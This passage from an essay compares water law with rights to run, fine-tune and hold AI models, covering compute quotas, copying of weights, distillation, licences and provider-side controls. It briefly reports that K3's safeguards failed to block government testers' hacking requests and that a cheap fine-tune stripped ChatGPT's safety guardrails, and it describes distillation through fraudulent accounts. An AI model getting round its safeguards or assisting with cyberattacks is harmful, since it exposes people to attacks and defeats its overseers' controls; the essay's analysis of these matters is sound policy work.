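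Victoria's delivery share also has a counterpart, a guaranteed rate of use at busy hours. The hospital in the earlier example uses 1.6 million tokens a day for its 200 summaries, an average of about 1,100 a minute. If doctors request half of the summaries between eight and nine in the morning, the hospital needs about 13,300 tokens a minute for that hour, twelve times the average. A monthly quota of 50 million tokens covers the volume but doesn't guarantee the rate. The provider could sell that guarantee as a separate right, with a fee the hospital owes whether or not it uses the rate, because the provider has to keep chips ready either way.

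A customer who reserves 100 chip-hours a day and uses 60 is like the farm that takes 100 units of water and uses up 60. The provider might lend the idle 40 chip-hours to someone else, who would lose them if the customer later used all 100, much as the downstream neighbour would lose water if the city took the farm's full diversion. However, the borrower would normally have accepted that risk by contract, while the neighbour in Colorado has a right to object. Unused chip-hours also can't be saved for later, whereas a dam can hold water for a dry year.

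Compute is therefore much more like water than weights are, but it covers less of the problem. Running a model and fine-tuning it both use chip time, so a quota measures how much a hospital computes without distinguishing between the two. It also doesn't settle which model the hospital may use. And a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own chips doesn't draw on the provider's capacity. So a right to compute could not replace the permissions to run, fine-tune and hold a model.

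### Effects on other people

The remaining match compares what rules do for outsiders. Suppose the hospital has used a model to summarise patient files and now wants it to recommend drug doses. The model and the number of tokens might stay the same, but a mistake could now do a patient much more harm. In water law, Henry Smith points out, an irrigator may vary the crop and the timing within limits, but needs approval from a board or court to switch to, say, power generation. A permission for AI could work the same way. The hospital could extend its summaries to another ward without asking anyone, but would need a review before using the model to recommend doses.

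The no-injury rule is only a partial guide for that review. It protects people who hold rights in the same river, and engineers can estimate their losses in acre-feet. Patients hold no rights in the model, and they could lose health or privacy rather than a supply. A reviewer would need some other baseline, such as the rate of dosing errors before the change. Smith notes that western water boards have increasingly gained authority to weigh the public interest as well as injury to other users. This broader review is the better precedent for AI, but it is less predictable because the public interest has no unit of measurement.

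The no-injury rule usually allows part of a change to be approved, and this feature does carry over to AI access. The city in the earlier example could move 60 acre-feet but not 100. Similarly, a reviewer could let the hospital's model suggest doses to a pharmacist but not send orders to the ward.

Victoria's water-use licence, which permits irrigation on a particular piece of land, is a closer fit. The AI counterpart would be permission to deploy a model at a named hospital for a named purpose. Both govern what happens at the place of use, and neither entitles the holder to a supply. But an irrigator can buy water from a different seller each year under the same licence, because one seller's water irrigates as well as another's. Models are not interchangeable, so a deployment permission would have to name the model version, or at least specify the tests a replacement must pass.

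Return flow is harder to match to AI access. A model's outputs may benefit people other than the customer, but they don't return to the model, and they were never part of it in the way that the farm's 40 acre-feet were part of the river. Usage data is a closer match, because records of the hospital's requests reach the provider, which might use them to improve the model for everyone if the contract allows it.

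If the hospital then moved to a copy on its own servers, the flow of data would stop and other customers might get a slightly worse model in future. Under the no-injury rule, they could object. It would be strange to give them that right here, because the data concerns patients and the hospital may be moving only to keep it inside the building.

*Federated learning* comes closer to return flow. Garrido-Merchán describes how each hospital in a consortium trains a shared model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model, which a coordinator combines. As with return flow, other members depend on what comes back to the common source. But a hospital sends back new work rather than the unused remainder of what it took, so unlike an irrigator, it can contribute more than it received.

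### The cost of keeping people out

Much of water law consists of rules about proper use, such as the requirement that a use be beneficial. Henry Smith explains this by the cost of information. Property law can protect a resource through *exclusion*, which keeps out everyone but the owner and lets the owner decide how to use it, or through *governance*, which lets several people in and regulates what each may do. A fence around a field is exclusion, and a rule about when villagers may graze their sheep on a common is governance.

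Exclusion settles basic questions with little effort, since a stranger only has to know to keep off. It takes much more effort when finer distinctions matter. A fence that keeps out trespassers won't stop a farmhand from pilfering. Governance takes a lot of effort from the start, because someone has to define and monitor each use, but the effort grows more slowly as the distinctions get finer. Smith expects property systems to rely on exclusion until governance becomes the easier way to add precision.

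To illustrate with invented numbers, let *p* be the precision of the rights, and suppose that one more step of precision costs 8 + *p* through governance and, on land, 2*p* through exclusion. The two costs are equal at *p* = 8, and exclusion is cheaper below that. On a river, where nobody can fence the current, exclusion might cost 6*p*, so governance becomes cheaper once *p* exceeds 1.6. If better meters cut the cost of exclusion on the river to 3*p*, that threshold rises to 4.

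The theory explains features of western water law that look wasteful by the standards of ordinary private property. Few streams had enough meters to measure quantities directly, so an irrigator acquired a right to water, for example, 200 acres at certain times, which determined the quantity. Restricting changes of use also protected return flow more cheaply than measuring it would have. Australia's titles fit the prediction about meters, since holders there trade measured volumes, but Victoria still licenses the use of water on each farm. Smith expects this too, because measuring a river will remain expensive.

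Smith presents the model as deliberately partial and discusses another explanation by the legal scholar Carol Rose. Rose argues that eastern rivers mostly turned mills, which left the water for the next mill downstream, so rules for sharing suited them. Western mines and farms used the water up, so priority suited that use. The two explanations are compatible but have different implications for AI. Rose's reasoning implies that weights hardly need a system of priority, because no use depletes them, while Smith's focuses on how hard it is to keep people away from them.

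Excluding users from a hosted model is easy, because the provider can close an account in a moment. The provider still needs rules about proper use for questions that controlling access can't settle, such as whether the billing department may use an account meant for doctors. But providers can rely on exclusion far more for a hosted model than they could for a river.

Once a developer has publicly released a model's weights, it is almost impossible to exclude people from using it. Its use can then be governed only through licence terms and whatever laws apply to particular uses. This makes a released model more like water than a hosted one is, even though it is never scarce. But governance may work less well than it does on a river, because officials can inspect an irrigator's ditch, which stays in one place, while a model on a private server may give no outward sign of misuse. Smith explains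 why people turn to rules of use when they cannot exclude others, but those rules may be expensive too, and Smith allows that a legal system may sometimes do best to tolerate some losses.

### Shared chips and shared models

The same distinction matters for AI resources that nobody owns outright. Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy covers institutions that hold such resources in common. It sorts these institutions by five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and by eight functions taken from Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. The functions include setting boundaries, monitoring, and imposing penalties that grow with the offence.

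BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM on a publicly granted supercomputer and released the weights. The chip time was rival, because other projects could not use the hours that went to BLOOM. The weights are nonrival, because another download takes nothing away from other users. A public supercomputer needs rules about who gets how much, and water law has many such rules. For the weights, the useful rules concern what people may do with them and who looks after them.

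Garrido-Merchán nevertheless counts all five layers as commons because each is "subtractable" in some respect. For models and data, this mostly means that hosting, documentation and upkeep take labour and equipment, which can run short. That is true, but it makes the maintenance scarce, not the model. A shortage of people to maintain BLOOM would be a reason to ask its users for contributions, but not to limit how many people run it.

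The taxonomy is more helpful for models that a developer gives only to approved recipients under a contract. Garrido-Merchán classes these as *club goods*, which members can use without depleting and the club can withhold from others. A hospital with a confidential copy of a closed model is a member of such a club. The weights are as nonrival as BLOOM's, but the club can still exclude outsiders as long as every member keeps its copy secure. Rivers have no close equivalent, because each new member would need a share of the water.

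Garrido-Merchán also argues that institutions which share only one layer are fragile, because whoever controls the others can still shut people out. This is more a plausible hypothesis than a finding, since it rests on few cases and on the author's qualitative ratings of how developed each institution is. It fits the hospital's situation, though, because free weights are of little use without chips.

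### Which terms carry over

The table shows how well each water term fits the part of AI access it is paired with. Some terms appear more than once because they fit one part but not another.

| Water term | AI counterpart | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Taking a copy of the weights | In part | Control passes to the holder, but the source loses nothing |
| Consumptive use | Fine-tuning | Fails | The original model is unchanged |
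| Consumptive use | Chip time | Matches | On a busy system, time spent on one user is lost to others |
| Instream use | Hosted inference | In part | Nothing leaves the source, but downloads don't threaten the use |
| Priority and shares | Reserved capacity and quotas | Matches | Both divide a limited supply in a shortage |
| Delivery share | Guaranteed rate at busy hours | Matches | Both ration peak capacity separately from volume |
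| Banking unused water | Saving idle chip time | Fails | Chip time cannot be stored |
| Return flow | Outputs | Fails | They do not go back to the source |
| Return flow | Usage data and federated updates | In part | Others may benefit, but neither is a remainder of what the user took |
| No-injury rule | Review of a new use | In part | Both protect outsiders, but the harms to patients are not losses of supply |
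| Water-use licence | Permission for one deployment | In part | Both govern a place and purpose, but models are not interchangeable |
| Rules of proper use | Terms on a released model | In part | Exclusion is costly in both cases, but misuse of a model is harder to see |

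## What cheap copying changes

Several of the water terms fit AI badly because downloading a model leaves the provider's file complete, while taking water from a river leaves less in it. Downloading is also fast. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits, which a line carrying 10 gigabits per second moves in a little over 13 minutes. An acre-foot of water weighs about 1,233 tonnes, so a 30-tonne tanker would need 42 trips to move it.

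One byte per weight is a realistic figure. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured it at 958.52 gigabytes. Newer models often use less space per weight. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights but stores most of them in four bits each, or half a byte. Hugging Face lists its files at 1.56 terabytes.

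| Model | Weights | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 33 billion | 65.5 GB | 52 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 958.52 GB | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes |

Real connections are often slower. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours to copy, which is inconvenient but feasible.

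People can also copy the copies. If everyone who had Kimi K3 sent it to one new person every 21 minutes, ten rounds would turn one copy into 1,024 in about three and a half hours. Each of the 1,024 people would have the whole model, whereas an acre-foot of water divided among them would give each person about 318 gallons.

### The argument from copying

These facts suggest an argument against dividing access to a model once its weights are out:

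1. Permissions are separate only if a grantor can grant one and withhold another.
2. Whoever holds usable weights can run, change and copy them.
3. Nobody can reliably recall the copies.
4. So once a developer releases the weights, the permissions to run, fine-tune and hold them are separate only as legal duties.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, but its third premise is familiar. For example, Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

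The first premise depends on what "withhold" means. In law, a grantor can withhold a permission just by refusing it, so the owners of Hohfeld's salad could let a guest smell it but forbid him to eat it. In practice, they would also need a way to stop him eating while he went on smelling. The argument uses the practical sense, so its conclusion leaves the legal duties in place. With hosted access, a provider can withhold a permission in this sense by switching off a hospital's fine-tuning while the doctors go on using the model.

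The second premise holds for any ordinary weight file, regardless of the contract. It doesn't apply to a customer using a hosted model, who has no weights, or to a hospital with a sealed machine, because the hospital has no usable copy.

The cost of hardware is a better objection to it. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 问舟 (2026) stresses that being able to download a model is far from being able to run it. K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, would fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at four, far too much for one machine with consumer graphics cards. Allowing 20% more memory than the size of the files, as before, Kimi K3 would need 24 chips of 80 gigabytes each, which would cost $600,000 at $25,000 a chip. A small clinic could therefore hold the model without being able to run it.

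But here the clinic's budget is what separates permission to hold the model from permission to run it, and the developer doesn't control that budget. The clinic could rent chips next year, or give its copy to a company that already has them, since copying requires only storage. Holders can also make a model smaller. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* describes a compressed version of Kimi K3 that someone other than Moonshot made and published. At 2.5 bits per weight, the model would take up about 0.9 terabytes and need 14 chips instead of 24, probably with some loss of quality. Whoever made this version had to hold the weights, change them and pass them on, three acts that separate permissions are supposed to keep apart.

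The third premise is a matter of degree for private copies. Suppose a provider gives a closed model to 20 hospitals under contract, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy to a thief or a careless employee. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, in the first year and about 63% over five years. These figures are invented to show how small risks add up. One leak may be enough to turn the private release into a public one, because a thief can put the file online.

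Until that happens, the provider can enforce its contract with the 20 hospitals. It knows who they are, can require them to delete their copies when the contract ends, and can sue any that refuse. It still can't be certain that a hospital has deleted every backup. With hosted access, the hospitals have no copies to delete, though the provider has to protect its own copy from theft.

The argument therefore succeeds for public releases. It is weaker for private copies, especially if they are few and well guarded, and it doesn't apply to hosting. Even for public releases, the remaining legal duties have some value, but they are most effective against the people the developer had least reason to fear. A hospital with lawyers and a reputation will probably obey a licence that forbids fine-tuning, while a criminal who wants the model for cyberattacks won't.

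### A decision that nobody can reverse

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. For about twelve days, people could run the model but not hold it, and Moonshot could stop anyone from using it by closing their account. Moonshot can still close accounts, but this no longer prevents anyone from using the model elsewhere.

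Water reforms are easier to undo than the release of a model. If Diamond Valley's plan fails, Nevada's state engineer can dissolve it after 2033 and go back to cutting pumping by seniority. The aquifer may be lower by then, but the state will still control the wells. A developer can move from hosting a model to releasing it at any time but cannot reverse that, so there is some value in waiting until it knows more about what the model can do.

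Waiting also has drawbacks. A hospital whose records must stay in the building cannot use a model that runs only on the provider's servers. And if an equally capable model is already public, waiting prevents little harm.

### Limits on something that doesn't run out

Water law caps what each user may take because other users would otherwise have too little. But when a hospital downloads a copy of Kimi K3, nobody else has less of it. Chips can still be scarce, but that is a reason to ration chips rather than copies. Water law's rule against waste also loses its purpose, since an unused copy on a hospital's disk deprives no one.

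A limit on the use of a model's weights therefore needs a reason other than scarcity, as Wyoming's limit on consumption did in *Basin Electric*. The main possible reasons are harm, security and cost recovery, and each supports a different kind of limit.

Preventing harm is a reason to limit who may use a model and for what purpose, but it is rarely a good reason to limit how much they use it, because a single request for help with a cyberattack can do more harm than 50 million tokens of patient summaries. A permission meant to prevent harm should therefore look more like Victoria's water-use licence than a share of the river.

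Security can justify a cap on the number of copies. If the provider in the example gave its model to 10 hospitals instead of 20, the chance of a leak over five years would fall from 63% to about 40%. This resembles a cap on water rights, but it limits risk rather than dividing a supply. The cap also stops making sense once the weights are public, because anyone can then download them.

Recovering costs is a reason to charge for access. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while an extra copy costs almost nothing. Suppose a developer spends $300 million and expects 1,000 customers, so it needs $300,000 from each. A clinic that would gain only $50,000 from the model won't buy it, even though supplying the clinic would cost the developer almost nothing. Nobody else gains when the clinic goes without the model, whereas if a high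 price stops a farmer from buying water, someone else can use it.

If a government tried to avoid this loss by requiring developers to be more open, customers might adapt AI models less, according to an economic model by Xu and colleagues. In it, a developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose, a customer adapts the developer's AI model for its own users, and a rival's model arrives later. If experience with the first model would make the customer likely to stay, the developer may charge a low fee at first to encourage adaptation. A rule requiring full openness also makes the rival's model easier to adopt, so the developer may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee immediately. The customer then adapts the model less than it would have without the rule.

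This result holds only under certain conditions, and "openness" here includes information and tools as well as weights. But it shows that a developer can respond to a rule about access by changing its price. Developers have also changed which weights they release without being forced to. Xu and colleagues note that Meta, which had made its Llama weights widely available, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI kept its flagship models closed but released a separate open-weight family, gpt-oss, in 2025.

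### Distillation

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, but they can distill it by sending it many questions and training a second model to give similar answers. The provider of the first model doesn't hold the second model's weights and can't switch that model off, even if it closes the account used to collect the answers.

The second model may differ from the original in size and design, so an adapter made for the original probably wouldn't fit, and it learns from the answers only about the kinds of question that someone asked. Though not a copy, it can still be a useful substitute, so permission to run a model gives away part of what the provider wanted to withhold. The provider can reduce this only by limiting what customers ask, what they receive or what they may do with it.

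AI companies described this happening on a large scale in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The hospital that requests 200 summaries a day would take about 219 years to reach that number. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

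Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief summary of another outlet's report, gives a later figure of 151 million exchanges for a single campaign attributed to Alibaba.

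The US government has made similar accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and concludes that distillation made their work much faster and cheaper.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in China's *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He described distillation as a widely used technique and the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and says that laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The two sides disagree over whether the accused companies had permission and how much distillation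 contributed to their models.

The second question is hard to answer because counting exchanges shows how many answers someone collected, but not how much those answers improved their model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers.

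The finished models provide indirect evidence. On Kimi K3's Hugging Face page, Moonshot reports results close to those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests. K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Claude scored 92.6%. On the broader Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, K3 scored 43.5% and Claude scored 53.3%.

The gap was larger in hacking. The British and American government institutes that test AI models had K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, and the leading US models reached 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Providers often block requests for help with hacking, so a copy trained on a model's answers would gain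 the model's general skills but few of its hacking skills.

That explanation is plausible, but Moonshot might simply have trained K3 less on such tasks. The gap can also close. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and a version of its successor, K3.1 Pro, solved 90.5% about three months later. Moonshot traced this ability to its training data and the tasks used in further training. A provider that blocks certain outputs can keep them out of a distilled model, but it can't stop the other company from developing the same ability by other means.

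### Restrictions built in before release

Moonshot released a different version of K3.1 Pro, not the 90.5% one. A provider that hosts a model can add a filter later, but a developer that publishes weights has to build its restrictions into the model before release. One method is to train the model to refuse certain requests, but this had not worked well on K3. The Decoder reports that K3's safeguards did not block the government testers' requests and that the model helped with both exploit development and attacks.

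For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to remove some of the model's hacking ability itself. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to security tasks in *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

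Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Maier reasonably calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's presentation implies, since anyone can now download a model that solves four out of five tasks.

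Moonshot's aim was also modest. It did not want its open weights to push hacking ability beyond what was already available, and it says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The result is defensible by that standard, particularly as DeepSeek's rival open model scores higher. But people who want more hacking ability than K3.1 Pro has can therefore get it from DeepSeek, because a restriction built into one model does not limit the others.

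Earlier versions are a problem too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, and K3's weights have been public since July. A well-funded organisation with a great deal of computing power and skill could therefore start from K3 and do all the further training without Moonshot's help.

Removing an ability also differs from withholding a permission because it affects every user. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old code for flaws, but those teams lose the same 9.5 points as the attackers. If Moonshot only hosted the model, it could offer the stronger version to a hospital's security staff and the weaker one to everyone else, but when it releases the weights, it has to choose one version for everybody.

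### Copyright's separate rights

Copyright looks like a counterexample to the argument from copying, because books and films are easy to copy, yet their owners have long sold separate rights in them. The US Copyright Act of 1976 gives the owner of a work the exclusive rights to reproduce it, to prepare *derivative works* such as translations, and to distribute copies to the public. For many kinds of work, the owner also has the exclusive rights to perform or display them publicly.

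The owner can transfer all or part of any of these rights, and the new holder can then sue infringers without the original owner. A novelist can sell the hardback rights to one publisher, the French translation rights to another and the film rights to a studio. Under the previous statute, from 1909, courts generally treated a copyright as indivisible, so anyone who acquired less than the whole had only a licence. Congress unbundled copyright in 1976, much as Victoria later unbundled its water rights.

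Some of the rights in copyright resemble the AI permissions. The right to reproduce a work corresponds to copying a model's weights, the right to prepare derivative works corresponds to fine-tuning them, and the right to distribute corresponds to giving copies to others. Running a model has no exact counterpart, because copyright doesn't reserve the right simply to use a work. Someone who buys a novel can read it as often as she likes. Some American courts have partly closed this gap for software by holding that loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy of it.

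It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. Even if it does, the rights would still be legal duties, which the argument from copying allows for. Copyright shows that legal duties can sometimes be enough, as they are for films, which raises the question of why they are enough there.

An unauthorised film or translation usually has to reach the public to make money, so the owner can find out about it. The company responsible often has assets, which makes it worth suing. The owner's loss is mostly financial, so damages can make up for much of it even years later. The film rights remain valuable even though some people watch pirated copies at home.

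Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 relies on similar conditions. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause that requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Anyone can check whether a popular app does so, and a company of that size has a lot to lose. A ban on fine-tuning would be much harder to check, because a hospital could alter its copy and use it for years without the altered model leaving the building.

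Copyright is therefore a good precedent for limits that help a developer recover its costs, because the developer can make money if most large customers pay, even if many small ones don't. It is a poor precedent for limits meant to prevent serious harm, because one person who ignores the licence may be enough to cause it. A studio can recover lost royalties from a pirate years later, but suing for breach of a model's licence can't restore patient records that a hospital lost in a cyberattack.

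## Enforcing one permission without the others

Separate permissions in a contract achieve little if the provider never learns of a breach or can't respond to one.

A permission is *separately enforceable* if the grantor can detect a breach of it and withdraw it while the holder's other permissions keep working. This test is a proposal, not an established legal standard. Suppose a provider lets a hospital run and fine-tune a hosted model, and the hospital's data team trains it on records that the contract excluded. The permission to fine-tune is separately enforceable if the provider can discover this and stop the training while doctors keep using the original model. If the provider could only close the whole account, it would have to cut off the doctors or tolerate the breach, and it would probably tolerate most breaches.

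| Arrangement | Can the provider detect a breach? | Can it withdraw this permission alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted inference | Excess volume, yes; a forbidden purpose, only by reading requests | Yes, by blocking requests to the original model | Passes for volume, in part for purpose |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Usually, because it receives the training data and can test the result | Yes, by refusing new training and deleting the trained version | Passes |
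| Inspection at the developer's site | Copying, if it controls the machines; misuse of findings, rarely | Yes, but the inspector keeps what she has learned | Passes for access, not for knowledge |
| Readable weights on the customer's servers | Rarely, without an audit | Only in law | Fails |
| Encrypted weights on approved hardware | In part, if the machine reports back | Yes, if the machine needs a key that the provider renews | Could pass |
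| Public release | Only if the use becomes visible | Only in law | Fails |

If the hospital keeps readable weights on its own servers, the provider can't reliably enforce a ban on fine-tuning separately from the other permissions, even if an auditor catches the breach. To be sure of stopping the fine-tuning, the provider would have to take back the weights, and then the doctors couldn't run the model either.

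### Who notices a breach

On a river, the people who lose water help enforce the rules. If the farm in the earlier example starts using up 90 of its 100 acre-feet instead of 60, the downstream neighbour gets 10 instead of 40 and has reason to complain. The neighbour may still struggle to prove the cause, because dry weather or another irrigator could also have lowered the river, and no gauge measures the return flow.

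A visible breach does not always lead to enforcement. In *Santa Fe Trail Ranches*, unauthorised irrigation continued for decades. But other users could have objected at any time, and the missing water gave them a reason to.

An unauthorised copy of a model gives the provider's other customers no such motive, because it takes nothing from them. The provider may lose some sales of access, but it can't tell a clinic that has an illicit copy from one that never wanted the model.

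Poor detection also weakens penalties. A penalty deters someone who cares only about money if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Under Young's plan for Nevada, an overdrawn farmer would pay three times the cost of the missing water. That is enough if officials catch more than a third of overdrafts, and with meters they should catch nearly all of them. If a provider discovers only one illicit copy in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed a hundred times the gain. For a clinic that saved $50,000, that would be more than $5 million. Few clinics could pay that, and common-law courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that they regard as penalties.

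A provider can improve its chances of finding an unauthorized copy by reserving a right to audit the hospital's servers, although an auditor may miss a copy on a portable drive. The provider could also alter each customer's weights slightly so that it could trace a leaked file to its source. That would help only after the file surfaced, and further training or compression might erase the mark.

### Controls on a hosted model

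A provider that hosts the model can act without waiting for a complaint, because every request passes through its machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they run, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen get the top rating, which means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. That is a lower standard than showing that the technology would satisfy a regulator or defeat a determined cheat. Ansari drew mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings and agreed exactly on five. The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to what providers were selling in 2026, but a weaker one to how well it works.

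**Accounts and keys.** A key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request. A provider can give the wards and the billing department different keys and block one without affecting the other. OpenAI lets organisations assign roles within each project and restrict access to approved network addresses. Ansari rates these controls as currently deployable. They keep out people without a key, but they don't show who is using one. If someone pastes the wards' key into the billing software, its requests for letters to insurers will look like requests from doctors. A customer can also open accounts under false names, as Anthropic says happened in the distillation campaigns against Claude.

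**Quotas** are also deployable, and every large provider uses them. Ansari reports that Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. The hospital in the earlier example needs about 13,300 tokens a minute in its busiest hour, counting outputs, so it would stay well within the limit. But the billing department could then use the remaining 16,700 tokens a minute.

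To enforce a limit on purpose, someone usually has to read requests. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days depending on the model. For customers it approves, OpenAI can also leave their content out of the logs or retain no data at all. A hospital has good reason to ask for this because its requests contain patient records. If OpenAI agrees, however, it can't check later that the requests were for summaries. The hospital could keep the logs itself and open them to an auditor, but the provider would then have to trust the hospital to keep them honestly. The technology for logging is mature, but the law on it is still immature. Ansari compares the monitoring of individual requests to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting.

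**Suspension.** Providers sometimes act on the violations they find. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president. Under Anthropic's published policy, the company first slows a customer's access, then suspends it, then ends it. Closing an account removes every permission at once, so to enforce one permission separately, a provider must also be able to suspend a single key, project or function.

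**Separate permission to fine-tune.** Ansari doesn't rate this as a control of its own, but enforcing it takes little more than the access rules that providers already have. The provider could let the data team start training jobs and limit doctors to sending requests.

A provider can't reliably predict how a fine-tuned model will behave by screening the training examples. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than a dollar on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and got a version of ChatGPT without its safety guardrails. Ansari explains that a model's tendency to refuse certain requests is part of its weights, so further training can remove it. A separate filter that checks each answer, or a limit on the account, is outside the weights and keeps working whatever the customer does to the model. A provider that wants to sell fine-tuning as a separate permission should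 put its important restrictions outside the model.

**Deletion.** When the permission to fine-tune ends, the provider can delete the hospital's trained version and leave the original running. Hosting companies already offer this, and it is the clearest case of withdrawing one permission without the others. But the hospital cannot check whether the provider has also erased its backups, or whether it has reused what the model learned for other purposes. None of Ansari's twenty mechanisms would prove that a provider had deleted a model.

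### Weights that stay locked

All these controls depend on the provider's machines, so they stop working when the hospital runs a readable copy on its own machines. Ansari rated the twenty mechanisms against several kinds of adversary, and judged seventeen inadequate and none fully adequate against a state that hosts models on its own infrastructure. A hospital is far more likely to cooperate than a hostile state, but it removes most of the same controls when it hosts the model itself.

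A provider might keep some control by supplying encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware. Some processors contain a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area whose contents even the machine's administrators can't read. The provider would send the encrypted file to the hospital, whose processor would produce a signed statement, called an *attestation*, identifying the software loaded in the isolated area. If the provider had approved that software, it would send a key, and the processor would decrypt the weights inside the isolated area. The provider could approve only software that runs the model and has no function for training it or exporting its weights.

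Requiring a key to run a model would separate running it from holding it and fine-tuning it. If a hospital held the model on its own server, the provider could make the permission to run it revocable by issuing keys that expire after a month. The model would stop when its key expired, without anyone having to visit the hospital. Shorter periods would let the provider withdraw permission sooner but increase the risk that a failed renewal cuts off the summaries the model writes for the wards. If the server had no internet connection, somebody would have to carry in each new key by hand.

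Locking the weights still wouldn't reveal what the hospital uses the model for, and a flaw in the processor could expose everything. Ansari rates attestation as "near-term", roughly two or three years from ready. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support the necessary isolation, and Google rents out machines that have it, but none of the four providers lets customers use attestation to check what happens behind its model API. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. The "near-term" rating is for a slightly different use, in which outsiders check what a host is running. Here the provider would be checking its customer, who has physical control of the machine and so more opportunity to tamper with it.

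A more ambitious method would have the hospital prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. The proof could show that the hospital had not altered the model that gave that answer, but it would not cover other copies in the building. Ansari estimates that the method is five to ten years away because producing the proofs takes far too much computing for large models.

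### Does copyright cover the weights?

Where technology can't enforce a permission, the provider has to rely on law. Copyright would be the most useful kind, because it binds people who never agreed to a contract as well as customers. A software company can sue someone who breaks certain licence conditions for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, argue that AI developers probably can't do this in the United States, because model weights are probably not copyrightable.

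Their argument begins with authorship. American copyright requires a human author, and under the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, the test is whether a human had creative control over the work and actually formed its expressive elements. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the individual weights. Nobody chose any of the 80,000 entries in the earlier example of a LoRA adapter. Copyright also excludes processes, systems and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

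One difficulty for this argument is that copyright protects compiled software, even though it consists of ones and zeros that people hardly ever read. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software still carries the programmer's expression because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not translated from any such code. The reply is persuasive for a large general-purpose model, whose developer could not have written the weights by hand or predicted them.

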